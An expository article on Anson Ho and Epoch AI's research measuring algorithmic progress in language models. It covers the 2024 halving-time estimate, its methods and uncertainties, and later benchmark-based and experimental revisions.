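# Anson Ho's research on algorithmic progress in language models

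## Anson Ho's work and what algorithmic progress means

Anson Ho is a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on artificial intelligence and studies what drives its development. Much of his research concerns algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the amount of computation needed to train an AI system to a fixed level of performance. Better chips make each arithmetic operation cheaper, while algorithmic progress comes from better designs, training methods and data that let a developer get the same result from fewer operations. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. Ho has since revised this account of algorithmic progress and used it to reason about what would happen if AI systems took over AI research.

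*Algorithmic progress in language models* appeared in the 2024 proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Ho and Tamay Besiroglu are joint first authors, and MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, also credits them with leading the paper. Besiroglu was affiliated with both Epoch and the MIT group FutureTech. Of the seven other authors, Ege Erdil, David Owen, Robi Rahman and Jaime Sevilla were at Epoch, Zifan Carl Guo and Neil Thompson were at FutureTech, and David Atkinson was at both Epoch and Northeastern University.

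Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who compiled information on hundreds of machine-learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. It now maintains databases of models, chips and data centres, tests new models, and builds forecasts from the results. When Epoch AI published *Announcing Epoch* in 2022, the founding team had seven members, including Ho, who had a physics degree from the University of St Andrews and had published two guides to other people's forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive.

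### The quantities involved

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For language models a rule of thumb gives it as

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

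In the 2024 paper, performance means how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over the passage. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, and lower is better for both. A loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, which means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

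A scaling law connects these quantities. Ho and Besiroglu's team started from one that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $E$ is the part of it that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the errors that come from a finite model and finite data, and they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. So a developer with more money can lower the loss by training a larger model on more text, without any new ideas.

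Measuring algorithmic progress requires separating it from growth in budgets. Suppose a laboratory uses $8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP in January 2020 to train a model that reaches a loss of 2.5. In January 2022, a second laboratory reaches the same loss on the same test text with $10^{21}$ FLOP. Since performance is equal, the eightfold reduction in compute is the efficiency gain. This is three halvings in 24 months, which gives a halving time of eight months.

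Now suppose the second laboratory had instead used $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, ten times as much as the first. Its model would have had a lower loss, but a chart of loss against date would not separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. In this example, effective compute grew 80-fold, tenfold from more training compute and eightfold from better methods. Someone who attributed all of that growth to better methods would greatly overestimate how fast progress would continue once training compute stopped growing.

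The second case is much closer to the historical record than the first. Developers scaled up their models in the same years they improved them, and Ho and colleagues list this overlap among the reasons their estimate is uncertain.

### From halving times to annual rates

Some researchers state the speed of algorithmic progress as a halving time and others as a factor per year. With a halving time of $T$ months, the conversion is

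$$\text{annual factor} = 2^{12/T}$$

A halving time of eight months is equivalent to a rate of $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8× a year, which Ho's later essays round to 3×. Sixteen months is equivalent to about 1.7× a year, and a rate of 10× a year means a halving roughly every three and a half months. When halving times are short, a difference of a few months changes the annual rate a good deal. For example, going from eight months to four raises it from 2.8× to 8×.

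The rate of algorithmic progress affects how soon a capability arrives. If building a future system with today's methods would take far more training compute than anyone can afford, the date it becomes affordable depends on how fast budgets grow and how fast the compute requirement falls. The rate also affects how long the first developer stays ahead. If a capability first appears in a model trained with 100 times the compute a smaller developer can afford, and the smaller developer's compute never grows, a rate of 2.8× a year closes the gap in nearly four and a half years, and a rate of 10× a year closes it in two.

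In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho (2026) argues that fast algorithmic progress could let leading laboratories build artificial general intelligence with much less compute, and therefore much sooner. If others can easily replicate the innovations, rivals would catch up shortly after each breakthrough, and novices might soon be able to train a model that could help them make biological weapons. Speaking to MIT CSAIL, Thompson stressed a benefit of the same progress, which is that performance once out of reach becomes available to more people each year.

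The catch-up arithmetic depends on the assumption that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. Ho and colleagues cautioned that they had no compelling evidence that modern techniques would let extremely small models match much larger ones.

### What the 2024 figure covers

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict text. Post-training is everything they do afterwards, such as fine-tuning it to follow instructions or training it to reason through a problem in steps. The eight-month figure covers only pre-training. Ho told MIT CSAIL that the approach does not measure progress on tasks like coding and mathematics, which developers can tune a finished language model to perform. A new post-training method that made a chatbot far better at mathematics would not change the 2024 estimate.

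The word "algorithmic" is also a little misleading. If a developer cleans up the training text and then needs less of it, the required compute falls even though the algorithm hasn't changed. The 2024 method cannot separate this effect from a real improvement in how the model learns. Ho now prefers the term "software progress" for this reason. In *AI software progress*, Epoch AI counts data quality and training techniques along with algorithms, and notes that "algorithmic progress" remains the common name.

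### Measurements before 2024

Image recognition researchers already had an established practice of fixing a level of performance and measuring how the compute needed to reach it fell over time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning. Hernandez and Brown argued for measuring efficiency because raw scores are hard to compare. Going from 94.99% accuracy to 99.99% is a much bigger achievement than going from 89% to 94%, and different tasks use different units, whereas a saving in operations means the same thing for every task.

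The two researchers, both then at OpenAI, used AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as their target. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. The researchers trained later architectures, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to match that score. By 2019 the most efficient, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the images and used half as many operations per pass. On this trend, the compute needed halved every 16 months. Over the same period Moore's law, the long-run improvement in hardware, would have cut costs 11-fold.

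OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares the result to inflation. A unit of compute could achieve more in 2019 than in 2012, so anyone comparing training runs across years should adjust for the difference, as economists do with dollars.

The 44× figure is less reliable than it looks. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and Hernandez and Brown calculated that stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30×. They also found that smoothing the learning-rate schedule often raised a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The method also doesn't capture the first appearance of a capability, when new ideas may reduce the computation required from an impossible amount to a merely large one. Hernandez and Brown thought these first appearances probably account for more progress than the efficiency gains that follow.

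They did have one result for language. On English-to-French translation, a transformer (the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models) matched a design from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. That is equivalent to the required compute halving about every six months, much faster than in image recognition, but it is based on a single comparison between two systems.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) objected to measuring progress against a single performance target. Older methods can reach an easy target with a bit more compute, which makes newer methods look unimpressive, but they might need an arbitrarily large amount to reach a hard one, in which case algorithms get credit for almost all the progress. They calculated that the choice of target could change the estimated rate of progress by around a factor of ten.

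Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to more than a hundred published image classifiers, using the compute and accuracy reported in each classifier's original paper. The model predicts accuracy from training compute, number of training images, and year of publication. They counted any improvement associated with the year, after accounting for compute and data, as algorithmic progress. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, an improvement of about 2.5× a year. The 95% confidence interval ran from 4 to 25 months, or from 8× to 1.4× a year, so the data were compatible with a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown had found. Nearly all the measurable gain came from better use of compute, and they detected no clear improvement over time in how well the classifiers used their data.

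Ho and his coauthors, including Erdil and Besiroglu, applied this approach to language in the 2024 paper, using loss instead of accuracy.

### Ho's later work on the subject

Most of Ho's writing on algorithmic progress since then has appeared in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's weekly newsletter, which has a different standing from the organisation's papers and formal reports. Epoch states that the essays reflect their authors' views and that it does not necessarily endorse them, so Ho's personal best guesses there are not official Epoch estimates.

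The first of these essays covered post-training, which the 2024 paper had left out. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the company's first model with reasoning training. This is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of one innovation. On the mathematics and science tests they looked at, it was on the order of ten. The following month, Ho, Yafah Edelman, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Jaime Sevilla wrote an essay on why OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. They argued that the company had concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

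In November 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill published *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, on whether automated AI research would set off runaway progress. A formal paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), followed in December. It put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale. This gave the team a second way to estimate efficiency gains, which produced higher figures than the 2024 paper. The other authors were David Atanasov of Epoch and Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

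Ho alone wrote the February 2026 essay on the "least understood driver", which surveys the available estimates and moves Ho's best guess to around 10× a year, with wide uncertainty. In April, again writing alone, Ho considered whether Chinese companies and developers of open models can keep up with the leading laboratories, for instance by training on the outputs of stronger models. In June, Ho, Denain and Joe Kwon proposed a way to track how much of AI research AI systems are doing. Epoch AI's list of Ho's 2026 publications also includes essays and reports on the pay of star AI researchers, redistribution after artificial general intelligence, the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, the revenues of Chinese AI companies, and the share of Nvidia's income that US growth statistics miss.

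## Estimating the halving time from published models

Ho and colleagues estimated the halving time mostly from other researchers' published results. They collected test scores for language models spanning a decade, fitted a scaling law that includes the date, and calculated the halving time from the fitted coefficients.

### The data

The team went through 226 papers and recorded about 410 language models with a perplexity score on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank. Researchers have tested language models on these text collections for years, so the team could compare a recurrent network from 2012 with a transformer from 2023. The two WikiText collections come from Wikipedia and share a test set, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set and vocabulary. The team evaluated 25 of the models itself.

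The method needs each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. All four were available for only 231 models, which span more than eight orders of magnitude in training compute. The team left out models that look up stored passages as they predict, compressed models, and models that learned from a larger model's outputs, because size and data probably affect their loss differently.

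Some papers report many similar models. The paper on OPT, a family of models from Meta, contributed 14. Treating all 14 as independent evidence would make the result look more certain than it is, so the main analysis uses at most three models per paper. This limit removed about 50 more models.

### Adding time to the scaling law

The scaling law from Hoffmann's team has no date in it. Ho and Besiroglu's team added one by letting each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

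$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

$Y$ is the publication date and $Y_0$ a reference year. If $\beta'$ were 0.7, for example, a token would be worth about two tokens from the year before. Putting these effective quantities into the scaling law gives

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_{\text{param}}}} e^{-\alpha_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta_{\text{data}}}} e^{-\beta_{\text{year}}(Y-Y_0)}$$

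Here $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ and $\beta_{\text{year}}$ set how fast each error term shrinks with time. Dividing each of them by the scaling exponent of its own term gives the growth rates $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$. Since training compute is proportional to $ND$, these two rates add up to the growth rate of compute efficiency, and the halving time follows from it:

$$g_C = \frac{\alpha_{\text{year}}}{\alpha_{\text{param}}} + \frac{\beta_{\text{year}}}{\beta_{\text{data}}}, \qquad T_C = \frac{\ln 2}{g_C}$$

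Each fraction compares how fast the loss falls with time to how fast it falls with scale. A year of progress can therefore look valuable either because the loss fell a lot that year or because extra parameters and data reduce the loss so little that matching even a small fall would take a lot of compute.

The formula also assumes that efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate and that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho called the second assumption "clearly false".

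### Choosing a specification

Researchers can write the formula in many ways. For instance, the rate of progress could differ between test sets, or progress could affect only the use of data. Ho and colleagues tried 15 versions, each with six strengths of a penalty that discourages large coefficients, for a total of 90 specifications. They compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the formula to every language model except one, predicting the loss of the one left out, and repeating this for each model.

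They chose a version they call model 7. It gives each test set its own constants $A$ and $B$, since some texts are harder to predict than others, but uses the same exponents and rate of progress for all three. Its mean squared error was about 0.048, and its predictions explained about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Model 10 had a slightly lower error, about 0.042, but they preferred model 7 because it has fewer parameters and gives a single rate of progress instead of one for each test set.

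The comparison does support including time in the formula. The team also fitted two versions with no algorithmic progress, and their errors were about 0.064 and 0.058, both clearly higher than model 7's. The comparison was much less useful for deciding what form the progress took. A version in which progress changed only the scaling exponents, so that newer methods would gain more from each increase in scale, predicted about as badly as the versions with no progress. A version that combined changing exponents with ordinary efficiency gains predicted about as well as model 7, but nearly all of its progress came from the efficiency gains.

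Model 7 also leaves out $E$, the loss that no model can remove, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Including $E$ gave a halving time of 5.4 months, close to the main result.

### From coefficients to a halving time

The fitted values for model 7 are $\alpha_{\text{year}} = -0.001$, $\alpha_{\text{param}} = 0.083$, $\beta_{\text{year}} = 0.038$ and $\beta_{\text{data}} = 0.030$. The calculation is then short:

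$$g_C = \frac{-0.001}{0.083} + \frac{0.038}{0.030} \approx -0.01 + 1.27 = 1.26 \text{ per year}$$

Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of $e^{1.26} \approx 3.5$ a year, and the halving time is $\ln 2 / 1.26 = 0.55$ years, or 6.6 months.

To measure the uncertainty, the team used bootstrapping, refitting the formula to 100 random resamples of the dataset. The median halving time was 6.1 months, with a 90% interval from 3.3 to 11.3. Much of that width comes from dividing by very small numbers. The 90% interval for $\beta_{\text{data}}$ runs from 0.020 to 0.050, and varying it across that range with everything else fixed moves the halving time between about 4.4 and about 11 months.

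The coefficients are not a reliable guide to how much progress came from better use of parameters and how much from better use of data. Taken literally, they mean that all of it came from data, which would be the reverse of what Erdil and Besiroglu had found for image classifiers. But the loss is a sum of a parameter term and a data term, so if losses fell over the years by more than scale explains, the formula can fit the fall about equally well by shrinking either term. In 1,000 resamples, $\alpha_{\text{year}}$ tended to be low when $\beta_{\text{year}}$ was high. Their sum was more stable, and it was positive in about 95% of the resamples.

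The cross-validation results also support this. Model 7, which allows progress in both data and parameters, had a lowest error of 0.0468. With the same test-set constants, a version that allows progress only in data had 0.0467, and one that allows it only in parameters had 0.0461. Ho wrote in the 2026 essay for Epoch AI that small changes to the optimisation setup sometimes moved most of the gains from data to parameters, while the overall result "seemed a lot more stable".

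### The preprint and the conference paper

The team published two sets of estimates, first in a March 2024 preprint and then in the NeurIPS paper. People quote intervals from both, but the intervals measure different things.

| Version | What the estimate covers | Median (months) | Interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Preferred specification | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 (95%) |
| Preprint | Ten best specifications | 7.8 | 1.5–17.6 (95%) |
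| NeurIPS | Preferred specification | 6.1 | 3.3–11.3 (90%) |
| NeurIPS | Pooled across versions of the formula | 7.5 | 1.7–22.5 (90%) |

The "5 to 14 months" in the preprint's abstract, which Epoch AI repeats in its summary, is the interval for the preferred specification. The "2 to 22 months" in Ho and colleagues' NeurIPS abstract is the pooled interval. It is much wider despite its lower confidence level, mainly because it includes variation between versions of the formula. It is therefore the better guide to how uncertain the estimate is. It corresponds to annual gains of about 1.4× to more than 130×, though the team was sceptical of the very fast end.

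Between the two versions, Ho and colleagues checked the dataset again and corrected errors, which lowered the preferred median from 8.4 to 6.1 months. They also changed how they pooled results. The preprint used the ten best combinations of formula and penalty, so one formula could appear several times with different penalties. The NeurIPS paper takes each formula once, with its best penalty. (Parker Whitfill later found a bug in the code, though Ho reports that it made little difference to the numbers.)

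The NeurIPS paper labels the pooled interval as 95% in its results section but as 90% in the abstract and an appendix. The 90% label is probably right, because a footnote gives a wider pooled range of 0.9 to 24.6 months, which is apparently the true 95% interval. The legend of the chart showing the main estimates also swaps the two medians, giving 6.1 for the pooled estimate and 7.5 for model 7.

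### Checking the estimate

The simplest check uses no scaling law. Ho and colleagues picked an older language model, looked for later ones with about the same perplexity, and measured how fast the compute needed to reach that perplexity had fallen. The halving time was 11.7 months starting from Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, and 16.6 months starting from ALiBi, a later transformer. Both figures fall inside the pooled interval but above the preferred specification's interval, which ends at 11.3 months. Each rests on only a handful of models, and the result depends heavily on the starting model. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues had found 14.9 months from Megatron-LM but 5.9 from GPT-2.

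Changes to the statistical method mostly pushed the estimate the other way. Including every model from each paper, and adjusting for the similarity between models from the same paper, gave 4.5 months. Adjusting for the size of each test set's vocabulary gave 5.5 months. Using only the language models trained on a benchmark's training text but not on its test text, about 85% of the total, gave 5.7 months. All three estimates are within the preferred specification's interval.

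The definition of training data mattered more. The main analysis uses the size of the dataset, regardless of how many times a model reads it. Counting every token read, including repeats, halved the median to 3.0 months, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 22. The team had good reason to avoid that measure, since some papers report between 100 and 1,000 passes through the same text and a model learns much less from later passes. Discounting repeats gave a median of 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on how the team treated models with an unknown number of passes.

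Papers do not all measure perplexity the same way, which is another source of error. The preferred estimate implies that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%. Ho and colleagues argue that testing practices cannot have changed enough from year to year to produce a fall that large. This seems right for a steady trend, but one-off changes could distort it. Splitting words into smaller pieces cut the perplexity of one older network by about 30%, roughly as much as three years of measured progress. The team acknowledges that the switch to smaller pieces may exaggerate the improvement around the time of the first GPT models.

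Context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use for its predictions, also grew over the period. The team roughly estimated that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. Whether to subtract this from algorithmic progress depends partly on how that progress is defined, since models needed new algorithms to handle long contexts efficiently.

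The fitted exponents are a more serious worry. They imply that loss falls roughly as $C^{-1/20}$, so doubling compute lowers it by only about 3.4%. That is close to an earlier scaling law from Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), but Hoffmann's team had found exponents of around 0.3. Calculating the growth rate involves dividing by the exponents, so values that are too small could make progress look too fast. Ho and colleagues point out that about 80% of their models with known compute used between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, a range in which the two earlier laws have similar slopes and are hard to distinguish using the data. Whitfill (2025) suggests in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the difference from Hoffmann's exponents may instead be a sign of bias in the method.

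### Algorithms compared with compute

With a halving time of 7.5 months, the nine years from 2014 to 2023 contain 14.4 halvings, which gives the paper's most quoted figure, a gain of about 22,000× from algorithms. This figure is very sensitive to the halving time. The preferred specification's median of 6.1 months would give more than 200,000×, and the slow end of the pooled interval only 28×.

Ho and colleagues compare this with growth in training compute of "around one-million-fold", based on earlier work that found a doubling about every six months. The million is a rough figure, since eighteen doublings in nine years give about 260,000×, while the paper's chart shows 17 million. With any of these figures, training compute accounts for somewhat more than half of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. With the preferred median halving time of 6.1 months and compute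 doubling every six, the split would be almost even.

The team did not observe a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×, in its data. It could hardly have done so, because that would require an early model trained with enormous compute and a recent one that matches it with very little. The 22,000× figure is therefore an extrapolation that assumes each innovation saves the same share of compute at every scale. The team warned that some innovations may stop helping as models grow and others may not help small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later tested this assumption with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

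In a second comparison, Ho and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement in predictions came from scale. This is difficult because the effects of scale and better training methods interact. Suppose a better method lowers perplexity by 10 points in a small model but by 3 in a large one. The method gets more credit if it is counted before the increase in size than after. They therefore used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order.

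Ho and his coauthors credited 60–95% of the performance gains to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. Better use of data explained about 44% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, a newer type of recurrent network, but only about 7% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-3. The team offers these percentages as illustrations, based on point estimates from its preferred statistical model.

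Ho and colleagues' preferred explanation for the falling share is that spending on compute grew faster than algorithms improved. Ho told MIT CSAIL that scaling compute has been crucial but is "only part of the puzzle". The fall does not mean that algorithmic progress slowed down. When the researchers let the rate of progress differ before and after a cutoff year, the later period was faster for every cutoff from 2016 to 2020. The difference was large only for the 2017 cutoff, and the test was too weak to rule out smaller changes.

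### The transformer and Chinchilla scaling

The main formula measures overall progress and cannot show which ideas produced it, so the team estimated the effects of two innovations separately. For the transformer, introduced in 2017, they added a constant that multiplies the predicted loss of transformer models. Fitted to data on 103 transformers and 127 other models, the constant corresponds to a 5.4% reduction in loss. Because loss falls slowly with compute, an older design would need 9.6 times as much compute to match a transformer (90% interval 4.3× to 34.5×). This compute-equivalent gain equals about two years of progress at the pooled rate.

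The estimate applies to a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, and at $10^{22}$ it drops slightly, to 8.4×. Three of the other versions of the formula gave notably larger gains. The team did not control for context length, so the result may also be too low for long passages, which transformers handle better than recurrent networks do. The range of "3x to 46x" in the paper's conclusion comes from the preprint, where the median was 7.2×.

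The other innovation was a better way to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law had led developers to build large models and train them on relatively little text. GPT-3, for example, used about 1.7 tokens per parameter. In 2022, Hoffmann's team showed that parameters and data should grow together, and trained a model, Chinchilla, that way. Ho and colleagues took the lowest loss achievable under Kaplan's law at each budget, then calculated how much compute it would take to reach the same loss under the Chinchilla law. The gain was 1.25× at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6× at the scale of PaLM, a much larger Google model from 2022.

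The preprint estimated the gain at 1.75× to 4×, and Epoch AI's summary still describes Chinchilla scaling as equivalent to 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. At the pooled rate, the revised figures are equivalent to only about two and a half to five months.

None of this gives much basis for predicting future rates. The coefficients describe pre-training up to 2023, and the formula has no term for the number of researchers or the compute they had for experiments. Ho and colleagues note that progress could slow if researchers have already found the easiest improvements, or speed up if investment and interest keep growing. According to Epoch AI's summary, the rate also depends on how far AI can substitute for human workers.

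## Checking the estimate against later models and experiments

Many of the gains in AI since 2023 have come from post-training, which the 2024 paper left out. In an August 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg partly filled this gap by estimating the compute-equivalent gain of OpenAI's o1 over GPT-4o. OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o, and reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute, yet o1 scored far higher on mathematics and science tests.

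### What reasoning training was worth

Ho and Berg started from OpenAI's GPT models without reasoning training, whose benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve to this relationship, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. The result was about 9× on GPQA diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. They repeated the calculation for two mathematics tests and for other OpenAI reasoning models. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. The gains ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×.

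Part of this gain comes from how people run the models. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, so it uses more compute on every question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, and its "extended thinking" mode increased its output by a further 10 to 20 times. Ho and Berg compared results with and without that mode and attributed roughly equal shares of the gain to training and to longer output, so a tenfold gain would be about threefold from each.

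Another weakness biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Later GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, so the fitted curve probably overstates the effect of compute alone and understates how much extra compute GPT-4o needed. Some of the larger gains are also hypothetical, because there may not be enough text for a training run of the size they imply.

The tenfold gain is a single jump on tests that suit reasoning models, and it can't be read as an annual rate. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement, and the gains were small on creative writing and on guessing where someone took a photograph. Developers also publish too little about their post-training compute to work out a trend.

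### Annual rates from benchmark scores

Estimating a rate from benchmarks requires a measure that works over several years. Most benchmarks don't last that long, since early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues dealt with this by fitting one formula to 1,324 scores:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(a(S-d)\big)$$

Here $S$ is the model's capability, $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $a$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models were evaluated on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit allows comparisons even between two models that share no benchmark.

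The team then related capability to training compute $C$:

$$S = k\ln C + b$$

The slope $k$ is the capability gained from more compute, and $b$ reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$.

To keep better methods from influencing $k$, the team used groups of models that differ in size but share a training recipe. Only three groups, all generations of Meta's Llama, had enough data. The average slope $k$ was 0.168, and among the most capable models $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, which gives $e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6\times$ a year. As in the 2024 paper, the calculation divides by a small and uncertain number. The three generations have slopes of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which give central estimates of 5×, 4× and 20× when each is used alone. The team was suspicious of the last estimate,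 from Llama 3.1, but had no strong reason to exclude it.

Other ways of analysing the same data gave rates from 2.7× to 20×. The low figures come from estimating $k$ across all models at once. Newer models have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes some of the improvement from methods to compute. The 20× comes from a regression on both compute and release date, whose effects are hard to separate because the two increased together.

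The team also estimated progress more directly, without assuming a slope, by tracking the least compute any model had needed to reach a narrow band of capability. The median estimate was 10× a year, but individual bands ranged from 2× to 400×. A pair of releases can badly distort such a trend. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around five times less compute. Treating that difference as one month of algorithmic progress would imply a yearly rate of $5^{12}$×, or more than 200 million×.

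Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, used a similar direct approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher combined Epoch's compute estimates with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages several benchmarks, for models released from 2023 to 2025. The median rate of progress across capability levels was 16× a year, and an average weighted by Scher's judgement was about 60×. At those rates, the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every 2.9 months and every 2 months, respectively. The median seems safer because one capability level implied a rate of about 30,000× a year.

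| Source | Method | Annual gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Slope from Llama models, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues | Slope from Llama models, most efficient models | 9× | 3–40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Least compute for a fixed capability | 10× | 2–400× |
| Ho and colleagues | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Slope from all models | 2.7× or 3.5× | 1.1–6.5× |
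| MIRI | Least compute for a fixed capability | 16× or 60× | – |

None of these is directly comparable with the 2024 figure, because benchmark scores include some of the benefit of post-training, while the compute estimates mostly cover pre-training. A rate above 2.8× could therefore reflect the wider definition of progress, a faster pace in recent years, or both.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

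Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability after someone has first reached it. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models when compute stays the same.

Catch-up can be faster because followers can learn from the leader. Suppose a laboratory spends $10^{26}$ FLOP on a record-breaking model, and a year later a rival matches it with $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by training on the first model's outputs. The compute needed for that capability has fallen 20-fold. But the leader can't use the same technique to make its next model as capable as one trained with 20 times the compute, because there is no stronger model to copy. Ho makes this point in the February 2026 essay for Epoch AI.

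Ho and colleagues therefore excluded models known to have learned from larger ones from their main analysis. Including them changed the central estimate only from 6× to 5×. This is weak reassurance, since developers often don't disclose how they trained a model.

### When laboratories differ in quality

Whitfill showed that the 2024 formula's assumption of equally good methods at every laboratory could bias its estimate in either direction. The objection is easiest to see by adding a term to the formula for effective data:

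$$D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)+\epsilon}$$

The new term $\epsilon$ measures how far a laboratory's methods are ahead of or behind that year's average. Researchers can look up the amount of data and the date, but they can't observe $\epsilon$. This matters more because laboratories can test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much to spend on a large run, so the amount of data they use may depend on $\epsilon$.

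If laboratories with better methods use less data because they can beat their rivals without it, models trained on large datasets will perform worse than expected. A regression will then underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much of the improvement to time, so it will overestimate the rate of progress. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, the regression will underestimate that rate.

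Whitfill simulated negative and positive correlations between data and quality, using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper and a true growth rate of 45% a year. The estimated growth rate was 93% with a correlation of −0.5 and 16.5% with a correlation of +0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much quality varies between laboratories, which Whitfill had to assume.

The 2024 paper's scaling exponent for data is about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. Based on this gap, Whitfill suggested as a first pass that the paper might overstate the rate of algorithmic progress by a factor of nine, which would turn a halving time of eight months into six years. Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

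Whitfill cautioned that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. One is that the formulas treat irreducible loss differently. The exponent of 0.37 describes only the part of the loss that more data can remove. The 2024 paper's preferred formula has no term for irreducible loss, so its exponent describes the whole loss, which shrinks by a smaller proportion as data increases. Some of the gap would therefore exist even if laboratories chose their datasets at random.

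### Gains that grow with compute

Experiments avoid this selection problem because the researchers choose the compute and methods themselves. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers on web text and swapped out modern components, such as the activation function, the normalisation method and the optimiser. Most improved efficiency by less than 2×. Together with the move from LSTMs to transformers, they gave a 7.9× gain at small scale, well short of the 21.7× from multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, brought the total to about 76×, compared with the 2024 paper's figure of 22,000× for 2012 to 2023.

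Gundlach's team found a possible explanation for the gap when it compared LSTMs and transformers at different sizes. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted each architecture's loss to a power of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer improved faster with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. (Ho quotes 6.3× and 26× from an earlier version of the paper.) With these exponents, the advantage grows as

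$$C^{0.093/0.067-1} \approx C^{0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The newer components had no comparable effect. Undoing four of them lowered the transformer's exponent only to 0.089.

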